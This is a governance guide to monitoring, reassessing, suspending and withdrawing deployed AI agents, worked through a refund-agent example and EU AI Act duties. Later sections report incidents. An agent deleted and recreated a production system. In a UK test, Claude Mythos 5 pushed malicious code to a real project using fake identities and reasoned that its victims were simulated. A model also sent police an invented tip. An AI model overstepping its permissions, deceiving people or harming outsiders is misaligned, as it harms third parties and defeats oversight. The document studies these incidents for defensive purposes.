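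The argument fails for irreversible actions, because detecting them quickly does not undo them. If the agent gives a stranger somebody's home address, an alert one second later is too late, so the shop needs evidence before release that a control blocks such leaks. Deleting records and paying money that the shop cannot recover raise the same problem, although a backup or a payment limit can make those losses tolerable.

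Slow social effects pose a different problem because they may never be visible. Suppose second-language customers hear from friends that the shop refuses people like them, and some stop asking for refunds. Over a year, their requests fall from 200 a day to 150. Those who still write may be the more fluent ones, so the group's error rate falls and R2's figures improve while the harm grows. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and others, who ask how an incident system could record harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them.

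Counting each group's requests over a year would help, but a fall of 50 a day could just as well come from a new competitor or a better range of shoes. To find out the cause, the shop would have to ask people who no longer write to it. Refund clerks lose their skills just as gradually, so there is no particular day on which an alarm should go off.

Finding a problem also doesn't ensure that somebody will act on it. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the shop, any of the four owners can halt the agent, but a reviewer who finds a problem on a Saturday may not be able to reach one. Halting the agent at full release also sends 2,000 requests a day back to staff, so an owner has a strong reason to wait for another day's figures.

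Monitoring can therefore justify releasing an agent when the rate of small, repairable errors is somewhat uncertain, but it is a poor reason to release an agent that might leak data or whose main effects will take years to appear.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

European law requires monitoring of high-risk systems from both the deployer and the provider. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants is. Once the rules for such systems start to apply in December 2027, an employer that uses one will have several duties under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*:

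- It must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider.
- It must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market authority without undue delay. Serious incidents have to be reported immediately.
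- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

Two of these duties can be weak in practice. If the provider's instructions are sparse, an employer can follow them while monitoring very little. If the provider hosts the agent, the employer may not control any logs.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to set up a post-market monitoring system. The provider must collect and analyse data, from deployers or other sources, on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check whether the AI system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, this includes how the AI system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for agents that call on other agents. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

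The European Commission was originally due to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026, according to the older wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The July 2026 amendment instead requires it to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Providers of hiring agents will then have three months before the duty begins, which is little time to build a data collection system that depends on their customers.

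There is good reason to involve both the provider and its customers in monitoring, because a single customer can easily miss a rare error. Suppose a hiring agent wrongly rejects one applicant in 2,000 because of an unusual date format. An employer with 500 applicants a year has about a 78% chance of seeing no such case. A provider with 100 customers of that size could see 25 a year, but only if the customers report what they find. Rao and colleagues found that the incentives to share such information are weak, and that privacy commitments to business customers can prevent it. Regulators are even further removed from the agent's operation, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that intermittent oversight leaves them unequipped to supervise agents effectively or intervene when necessary.

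Under the Act, a provider monitors a system to check its "continuous compliance". This presupposes that the system complied when it was released, so monitoring does not replace evidence gathered before release.

### Taking findings back to the assessments

IMDA advises deployers to add what they learn from monitoring to their training data and evaluations. The shop doesn't train the model, but it can add every confirmed error to its test cases, along with several rewordings of the same request.

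The shop should also use findings to update the figures in its risk assessment. Suppose the automatic stop fails one night and staff take four hours to notice that the agent is refunding everybody. The loss is about $13,300, so the $3,300 in the shop's statement of residual risk is no longer credible. The chief operating officer, who accepted the smaller figure, now has to decide whether to accept the larger one. Findings can also lower the figures. If reviewers find 15 errors in a month's 3,000 sampled decisions, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, and the expected cost of routine errors drops from $800 a day to $400.

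For the impact assessment, the reviewers need to count the errors and record whom each one affected. If five of those 15 errors concerned people who had received the shoes as a gift, the shop has found a group that is mentioned in its assessment but not covered by its requirements. Five cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they are enough to justify sampling gift cases separately for a month and talking to the clerks who first raised the problem.

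## Changes that call for a new assessment

Reviewers usually discover that the agent has got worse only after it has made mistakes with customers. But the shop makes many changes itself, and it can test those before they reach customers.

An assessment is evidence about an agent with a particular model, system prompt and set of tools, working for particular customers under a particular returns policy. If the shop tests the agent in March and replaces its model in June, the March results are still true, but they describe the earlier agent. Drift can also make an assessment out of date, so it needs a review date as well.

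A reassessment trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that requires the deployer to repeat part or all of an assessment. The shop should choose its triggers early because, once a change is ready, somebody wants to release it, and an engineer who has spent two weeks on a new prompt can easily believe that the change is too small to need a reassessment.

IMDA added advice on managing changes in version 1.5 of its framework. It gives four kinds of trigger:

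| Trigger | IMDA's examples | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Model updates, changes to tools | The supplier offers a new model |
| **Environmental** | A shift in domain or business context | The shop starts selling sofas, which customers cannot post back |
| **Performance** | Unusual behaviour, worse results | A second sample confirms the daily alarm |
| **Regulatory** | Changes in compliance requirements | A new law gives customers longer to return goods |

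It also suggests three levels of review. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, can get a lighter review. Material changes, such as using a new model or adjusting the agent's autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

IMDA does not specify what each review contains, so the shop has to decide. For a minor change, an engineer might run the fixed set of old requests and have a colleague approve the result. For a material change, the shop would repeat the tests for all four requirements, update both assessments and get the four owners' signatures. Using the agent's records to decide who may pay in instalments would be a critical change, and the shop should not make it until the chief operating officer has seen a new risk assessment.

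### Five hard cases

Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to refund items that arrive "damaged", and an engineer changes the word to "faulty" because it sounds more natural. Shoes that a courier crushed are damaged but arguably not faulty, so the agent might start refusing these customers. IMDA would allow a lighter review for this edit because it is a prompt refinement. That is reasonable only if the review includes a test that reruns old requests. The change is minor if the agent's decisions stay the same, but if many of them change, the shop should treat the edit as material, however short it is.

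A supplier's silent model update clearly deserves a full review, but the shop won't know about the update, so the weekly run of old requests has to trigger that review. If the new model decides 4% of requests differently, about eight answers in a set of 200 will change. The shop also needs to know how many change in an ordinary week. If the usual number is two, eight is a strong sign that something has happened. By the time the run detects the update, customers will have been dealing with an untested model for up to a week, so a contract that fixes the model version is much better.

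A new tool can affect work that seems unrelated to it, because the model receives the list of tools with every request. Suppose the agent gains a tool for cancelling accounts. A customer who writes "just cancel everything" used to get a refund, and might now lose an account as well. The shop therefore has to repeat its refund tests with the new tool available, as well as test whether the tool cancels the right accounts.

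A new kind of user is easy to overlook as a reason for a new assessment, because the software stays the same. Suppose the sales team starts selling to sports clubs, which order 30 pairs of shoes at a time. Most of their claims will exceed the $100 limit and go to staff, who may not have time for them. The sales team therefore has to know that a new kind of customer calls for a new assessment. In this case the shop should begin with the impact assessment, because it doesn't yet know how the agent might affect these customers.

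Small changes can also add up. Suppose the agent has an error rate of 0.5%, and each of six prompt edits raises it by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting any one of these increases would take tens of thousands of checked decisions, so each edit would probably pass its review. Together, the six edits raise the error rate to 1.1%, which violates R2. The shop should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with the previous week's version, and repeat the full test after a set number of edits. That test allows five errors in 1,049 decisions, so an agent with a 1.1% error rate has only about a 3% chance of passing it.

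To count edits, the shop needs a record of them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the EU's documentation rules into questions for providers, suggests recording the date of each change, the person responsible, the stage in the system's life, and the justification. The shop should also record the grade of review and who chose it. That person should not be the engineer who wants to release the change.

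### Substantial modification in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as an agent that ranks job applicants, must complete an initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which makes such changes much more expensive than others. This applies even if only the current deployer will continue to use the system.

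Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system is on the market or in use, that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, and assessed and documented them.

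A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a system becomes the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that this gives deployers a reason to adjust a model through prompts rather than further training. They could then argue that they had not really changed the system, even if the effect was the same.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the definition of a substantial modification to a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear, though any of them could affect who gets an interview. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the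 latest year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model.

Whether a change calls for a new assessment often depends on what the provider wrote in its first one. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, which affects how often anyone has to repeat it. This could become a loophole, because a provider that writes "we will replace the model from time to time" has foreseen the replacement but not its effects. A planned change should count as foreseen only if the provider has also set limits on the results and a test for them.

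The definition is harder to apply to agents because some of their changes don't happen at an identifiable time. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. An agent that chooses among documented tools is working as the provider planned. An agent whose model learns from use may have undergone a substantial modification if the provider did not plan and test for it. The hardest case is an agent that gradually builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. The Act took the idea of substantial modification from EU product law, where the test for software was designed for separate updates. Nannini and colleagues consider the mismatch between this test and gradual change the deepest tension in the current rules.

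Connected systems raise a similar problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to warn nurses when a patient gets worse. The second system uses the first one's scores to set the sensitivity of its alarm. The first system's provider makes a planned update that improves its scores for elderly patients. The alarm may now work less well, although nobody has changed it and neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

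Scholars have proposed two main kinds of solution. Schnurr wants regulators to publish criteria, a list of the layers at which changes occur (the model, the wider system, its safeguards and the organisation around it), and examples of changes that do and do not call for a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues want providers to save versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, measure its behaviour against the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. For agents that help decide on credit, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) similarly proposes turning adaptation into versioned, tested and recorded changes.

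Regulators could use both published examples, which would help with deliberate updates, and saved versions, which would help with gradual change. The difficult part is choosing a threshold high enough that ordinary variation doesn't set off constant reassessments, but low enough that the agent can't change a great deal without one. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

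### Replacing the refund agent's model

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop can choose its own threshold, and R2 already sets one. Suppose the supplier offers a new model after 100 days at full release. By then, the shop has 10,000 logged requests with agreed answers from the reviewers' daily samples. Engineers run the new model on these requests with the payment tool disconnected, giving it what each customer wrote and what the tools returned at the time.

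The new model makes the same tool calls and reaches the same decision as the old one on 9,600 requests. Reviewers had found 60 of those decisions wrong, so the new model gets them wrong too. On the other 400 requests, it does something different, such as asking the customer a question the old model never asked. The log contains no reply to that question, so nobody knows how the request would have ended.

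The new model's error rate would be 0.6% (60 in 10,000) if all 400 requests ended correctly, and 4.6% (460 in 10,000) if they all ended wrongly. Although the two models agree on 96% of requests, the new one could make more than four times as many errors as R2 allows. A longer log would not narrow this range, because 20,000 requests at the same rates would leave 800 results unknown.

Reviewing the 400 cases can settle the question. For each case, a tester plays the customer, using the details on record, until the new model reaches a decision, then compares that decision with the agreed answer. At five minutes a case, this takes about 33 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 800.

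R2 allows 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the new model has already made 60, so it meets the limit on this log if at most 40 of the 400 are wrong. But the log is only a sample of the requests the shop will receive, so to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, the shop should accept no more than 23 errors among the 400.

The limit for second-language customers needs its own calculation. About 1,000 of the logged requests come from this group. If 150 of those are among the unknown cases, and six of the other 850 are wrong, the group's error rate is between 0.6% and 15.6%. The group stays within the limit only if no more than four of the 150 are wrong.

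The review cannot measure how many customers would give up, because testers answer every question. The shop should therefore release the new model in stages, even if it does well in the review.

### What old logs can show about a changed agent

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a more general method for assessing the risk of a change before making it. It extends Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios to systems that are already running and have incomplete records. The deployer replays each logged run up to the first point where the changed agent would act differently. There are three possible results:

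| Result of the replay | Evidence the deployer needs | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The changed agent acts as before throughout | The log, because the recorded result carries over | The 9,600 requests on which the models agree |
| The change ends the run early | The log up to that point, and a stated assumption about the value of stopping there | A new rule sends every claim about an injury to staff, and the shop assumes that staff decide 99% of them correctly |
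| The agent goes on, but differently | Similar cases in the log, new runs, or a range from best to worst | The 400 requests on which the models differ |

The assumption in the second row can determine the result. If the shop assumes that staff never make mistakes, sending them more cases will always appear to reduce errors. Zhao and colleagues advise deployers to state such assumptions, and the rule for approving the change, before seeing any results.

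The method also assumes that nothing else changes. If the supplier updates the model in the same week as the shop adds its rule about injuries, the old runs no longer represent the agent. A second assumption is that the agent does not anticipate the change, so it acts as before until the change takes effect. The shop would break this assumption by describing the new rule in the system prompt, because the prompt is part of the model's input from the first step. The deployer cannot confirm either assumption from the logs and needs other grounds for it, such as a contract that fixes the model version.

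A log is useful for this purpose only if it contains the right details. Suppose it shows that the agent revealed an address in a conversation about an injury, but not whether the customer had already mentioned the injury. The new rule would have prevented a leak after that mention but not before it, so the log can't show whether the rule would have helped. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a log that recorded harm at each step could support a claim that a change would keep harm to at most 6.4% of runs. Without that detail, the lowest limit the log could support was 15.9%.

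R4 already requires the time and result of every action. The shop should also keep everything the model received at each step, and record when any harm occurred. To start new runs from the middle of an old one, it needs saved copies of the system's state at that point.

The main experiment used a coding agent in an isolated test environment, where harm meant breaking a set policy. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 runs and two proposed versions of a control on the agent's actions. They decided beforehand to approve a version only if, at 95% confidence, harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. They then reran only the parts that the log left open:

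| | Harm, from the log alone | Harm, with targeted reruns | Harm in a live test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First version** | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Decline |
| **Second version** | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, because both ranges include 25%. The targeted reruns were enough for both, and the live test led to the same decisions. The reruns took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. That comparison excludes the original log, which is fair for a deployer that keeps logs anyway. The reruns slightly underestimated harm both times, so a deployer should be cautious about a result just inside its limit.

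This is good evidence that targeted reruns can work, but it comes from one family of fairly small models in test environments. The results for a change of model are much less encouraging. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged runs with a new model, it reproduced none of them, so every run would have had to restart from the beginning.

The shop's 96% agreement is possible because refunds take few steps and the shop uses a looser standard. It counts two runs as the same if the tool calls and decision match, even if the messages are worded differently. But customers might reply differently to different wording, so some of the 9,600 results may not carry over. The shop should also complete new runs for a random sample of those requests, and enlarge the sample if any end differently.

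### Keeping up with new models

Suppose a full review takes 100 hours of staff time at $32 an hour, or $3,200. If the new model cuts the error rate from 0.8% to 0.6%, it prevents four wrong decisions a day, saving $160 at the average refund. The review pays for itself in 20 days. If another model arrives after a month and the shop reviews that one too, the shop has gained very little.

New models can arrive faster than a deployer can review them, and old ones can disappear just as quickly, as with GitHub's Copilot. But the deployer doesn't have to adopt every new model. It could review one release in three, or only those expected to fix a problem it has, such as errors with second-language requests.

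If the shop stays on the old model, most of the earlier evidence remains relevant, and the shop already knows many of that model's weaknesses. But attackers may learn those weaknesses too, and the shop's customers and products will keep changing, so the other triggers still apply. If the new model is better, staying also means that customers continue to suffer errors the shop could have prevented.

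This burden can be greater for high-risk systems. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that after a substantial modification, providers have to finish a new conformity assessment and wait for new certificates. A provider might therefore keep using an older model even when a newer one makes fewer mistakes. Schnurr explains that under the EU's guide to its product rules, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This reduces the burden somewhat, but switching to a new model may leave few aspects unaffected.

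Most deployers can stay on an old model only until the supplier withdraws it. The shop's contract should therefore guarantee enough notice to complete a full review and fix any problems it finds. If the review takes six weeks and the supplier gives four weeks' notice, the shop will have to choose between running a model it has not finished testing and returning 2,000 requests a day to its staff.

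## Incidents, suspension and withdrawal

The shop may also have to return 2,000 requests a day to its staff without notice because the agent has done something harmful. An incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did, through the agent's actions, and that needs a response. Counting only events that need a response keeps the number of incidents manageable, since R2 allows up to 20 wrong decisions a day and nobody could investigate each one.

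| | Example | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| **Error within the permitted rate** | The agent wrongly refuses one $40 refund | Repays the customer and adds the case to its tests |
| **Incident with harm** | The agent gives a customer someone else's address | Starts the full response |
| **Near miss** (an incident without harm) | The agent emails the address to the wrong person, but the email bounces | Investigates just as thoroughly, with nobody to compensate |
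| **Complaint** | A customer writes that her refusal was unfair | Checks the decision, which may turn out to be correct, an ordinary error or part of an incident |

Errors within the permitted rate become an incident if they share a cause, as the wrong refusals to second-language customers did.

In a near miss, only luck or an unusually careful person prevented the harm, so the shop probably lacks a control it needs. If the payment tool rejects a payment of $100.01, that is not a near miss, because a control worked.

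### Responding in order

Suppose the agent approves nearly every request for an hour and the automatic alert stops the payment tool. The supervisor first decides what else to stop. After a payment fault, the agent may still be safe to use for questions about deliveries. If it had revealed an address instead, the supervisor should shut it down completely, because it can leak another in any reply.

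Next, before anyone repairs anything, engineers save the logs, the prompt, the agent's memory and the versions of the model and tools. An engineer who fixes the order tool first may erase the evidence of what was wrong with it. The shop should also ask its supplier to keep any records it would normally delete.

Then the shop undoes what it can. In that hour the agent approved about 83 requests. If it normally approves 80%, the shop owed about 66 of those customers a refund anyway, and about 17 payments of $40 each, or $680 in total, were wrong. Staff can recheck all 83 in under three hours. The shop might decide not to ask those 17 customers to return the money, but it should still identify the payments.

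People harmed by the agent need to know soon enough to protect themselves. If the incident exposed personal data, EU law normally gives the company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) mentions that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

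Anyone investigating the cause of an incident should also search for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The shop should likewise search every conversation in which the agent could have leaked an address, including those where a control should have prevented it.

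Finally, the shop revises its requirements and assessments and writes a test that reproduces the fault. The agent restarts only when it passes that test and all four owners have signed.

### Stopping halfway and falling back

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If each request takes six minutes, about eight are in progress at any moment, and a sudden stop interrupts all of them. The agent may have told one customer that her refund is on its way but not yet requested the payment. In another case, it may have sent the money without recording it, so it could pay again after a restart.

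The payment tool can prevent the double payment by giving each refund a reference number and rejecting a second payment with the same number. For less urgent stops, the software can let the agent finish its current step and then pass the case to staff with a list of what it has done. If the next step might reveal an address, the supervisor should stop the agent at once, even if that leaves eight cases half-finished.

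To keep answering customers while the agent is stopped, the shop would need 20 clerks, each handling 100 requests a day. If it has kept only five, the queue grows by 1,500 requests a day, and anyone who writes more than about 16 hours after the stop will wait longer than the shop's 48-hour limit. IMDA recommends that staff maintain their basic skills, partly for business continuity, but this doesn't make up for having too few clerks.

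Simpler software could handle some of the requests. For example, a fixed rule might pay refunds of up to $100 when the warehouse has scanned an unopened parcel. If the rule settles 60% of requests, eight clerks could handle the other 800. But if a broken order tool caused the incident, a rule that relies on the same tool would repeat the incident. The fallback therefore needs its own access to reliable records, and staff need to practise using it beforehand.

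### The Kiro interruption

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage of Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The *Financial Times* linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Amazon never published its internal report. By The Decoder's summary of the claim, the agent deleted and recreated a customer-facing system.

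| | The press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervention | User error, in the form of misconfigured access controls |
| **Scale** | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| **Approval** | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
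| **Second event** | Another disruption involved an AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The *Financial Times* article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* also quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". This does not rule out an internal effect.

The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro's reputation. But both accounts agree on the facts that matter most to a deployer: the interruption happened, an AI tool was involved, and the engineer using it had more access than intended. The duration and the deletion are less certain because Amazon addressed neither in its public reply.

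The list of permissions in Kiro's deployment plan should have prevented this. The *Financial Times* article reports that employees treated AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. A second person's approval was apparently required, but nothing enforced that requirement for these changes. Kiro's request for authorisation was a poor substitute, because the engineer who wanted the problem fixed would also have been the one to approve the fix.

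Amazon afterwards added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This enforces the missing check whether a person or an agent makes the change. It may work less well if the reviewer sees only a routine access request and not what the agent is going to delete.

### The July 2026 test

The UK's AI Security Institute tests what AI models could do in a cyberattack. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

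In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, according to Bot Mutiny, and the code never entered the project. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, so this was a near miss, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

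Several of the institute's choices made the behaviour possible:

- It had deliberately opened internet access so that agents could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure the models' full abilities.
- In some runs, faulty instructions put the intended route to the data off limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs that had the correct instructions.
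- It had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

The actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. The institute then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

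A written limit would have been only partly effective. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received the faulty instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven.

In October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its earlier work and resumed the run in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, although when asked directly it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

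The model often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects contain such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that they don't know enough about the model's training to establish the cause. They found similar problems in other models.

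Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same run. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from an early point, but in 13% when Anthropic had edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself in 2% of cases, or 5% with edits showing that the developers were real. A deployer therefore needs a way to stop an agent from outside, and should not count on the agent to reconsider once it has started.

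Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that these models behaved well because they recognised a test. The simulations can't establish the cause, so a deployer should keep its permission limits even for a model with good results.

The exercise was a deployment as well as a test, because the agents' actions reached real people. Those people had not agreed to take part, and an impact assessment would have needed to include them. UK AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A more capable model should have triggered a reassessment.

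There was also no requirement protecting outsiders, and the institute had no control that could have enforced one and no live monitoring to detect a violation. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, by contrast, the tests were required to run without internet access, but nothing enforced this and a misconfiguration left access open.

The institute now requires a reason for granting internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed, and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Telling the model it has no access may be false, and may lead it to mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

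### Is the agent to blame, or the person who configured it?

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or through manual action. The programmer Simon Willison similarly found the attacks in the July test "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters. Narrower access would have prevented both incidents, and access is the part a deployer can change the same day.

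The replays and a rough comparison between models are good evidence that the choice of model matters as well as the settings. Under the same broad conditions, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, though the instructions varied. Anthropic accepts both explanations. It blames a failure of operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

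Amazon's comparison also leaves out a difference between agents and ordinary tools. A script with too much access usually does only what its author wrote, while an agent that fails at one approach may try every other approach its permissions allow. An overly broad role that poses little risk when a script uses it can be dangerous when an agent does, so a deployer should review an employee's permissions again before giving them to an agent.

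"User error" is also too narrow if it means only the engineer at the keyboard. Somebody at Amazon granted that role, and somebody decided that a second approval was unnecessary. Amazon's remedy was a general rule for production access, which suggests a weakness in the organisation rather than one careless employee. At the shop, the head of payments should answer for a payment tool with no limit, even if a clerk started the conversation in which the agent exploited the missing limit. The supplier should answer for a model that behaves worse than it promised. Each can fix its own part without waiting for the other to accept blame.

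### Reporting serious incidents under EU law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
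- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it needs more time to investigate.

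A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An employer that found its hiring agent had unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, for example, could not wait for the provider to finish investigating before reporting to the authorities. The provider then has to assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suspending the agent and saving a copy is therefore safer than patching it straight away.

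The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it should start to apply to hiring agents in December 2027 but probably won't apply to the refund agent. The July test also would not have met the definition of a serious incident if nobody was harmed. A deployer that records only what Article 73 covers would have no record of near misses, which warn of problems before anyone is harmed. The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of an incident, so poor monitoring delays both its discovery and the report.

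### Withdrawing the agent

Suspension is temporary, while withdrawal ends the deployment. Any of the shop's four owners can suspend the agent, because a mistaken suspension costs little more than overtime. The chief operating officer, who accepted the residual risk, should decide whether to withdraw the agent, but should not be able to restart it over an owner's objection.

The shop should write its criteria for withdrawal before release, since managers who have spent a year on an agent will find reasons to try one more repair. It might withdraw the agent if:

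- error rates for second-language customers exceed 1% again after two attempts to fix them
- the shop can no longer enforce a control on which its risk assessment relies
- an incident raises the residual risk above what the officer will accept
- the supplier retires the model before the shop has approved another
- fixed rules and clerks could do the work as well for less money

Switching off the model is only part of the job. In the July test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ending the first run had not ended its effects. The shop therefore has several things to close down:

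| | What to do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Open cases** | Pass each one to a clerk, with a record of what the agent has done and promised | Every open request has a named clerk |
| **Credentials** | Revoke the agent's access to payments, orders and email, and close any accounts it opened | A test payment with the old credentials fails |
| **Stored memory** | Save a restricted copy if investigators need one, then delete the working memory | A replacement agent cannot retrieve the old notes |
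| **Data** | Keep logs as long as the law and open disputes require, and have the supplier delete copies it no longer needs | The supplier confirms the deletion in writing |
| **Dependent processes** | Redirect everything that uses the agent's output | Each process runs for a day without the agent |

Processes that depend on the agent are the easiest to miss. The warehouse might put returned shoes back on sale only when the agent marks an order as refunded, so after the withdrawal the shoes would stay in the warehouse while the website showed them as sold out. Before a planned withdrawal, the shop can switch the agent off for a day to see what stops working, and switch it back on if necessary. In an emergency, the shop has to revoke the agent's credentials first and deal with the dependent processes as they fail.
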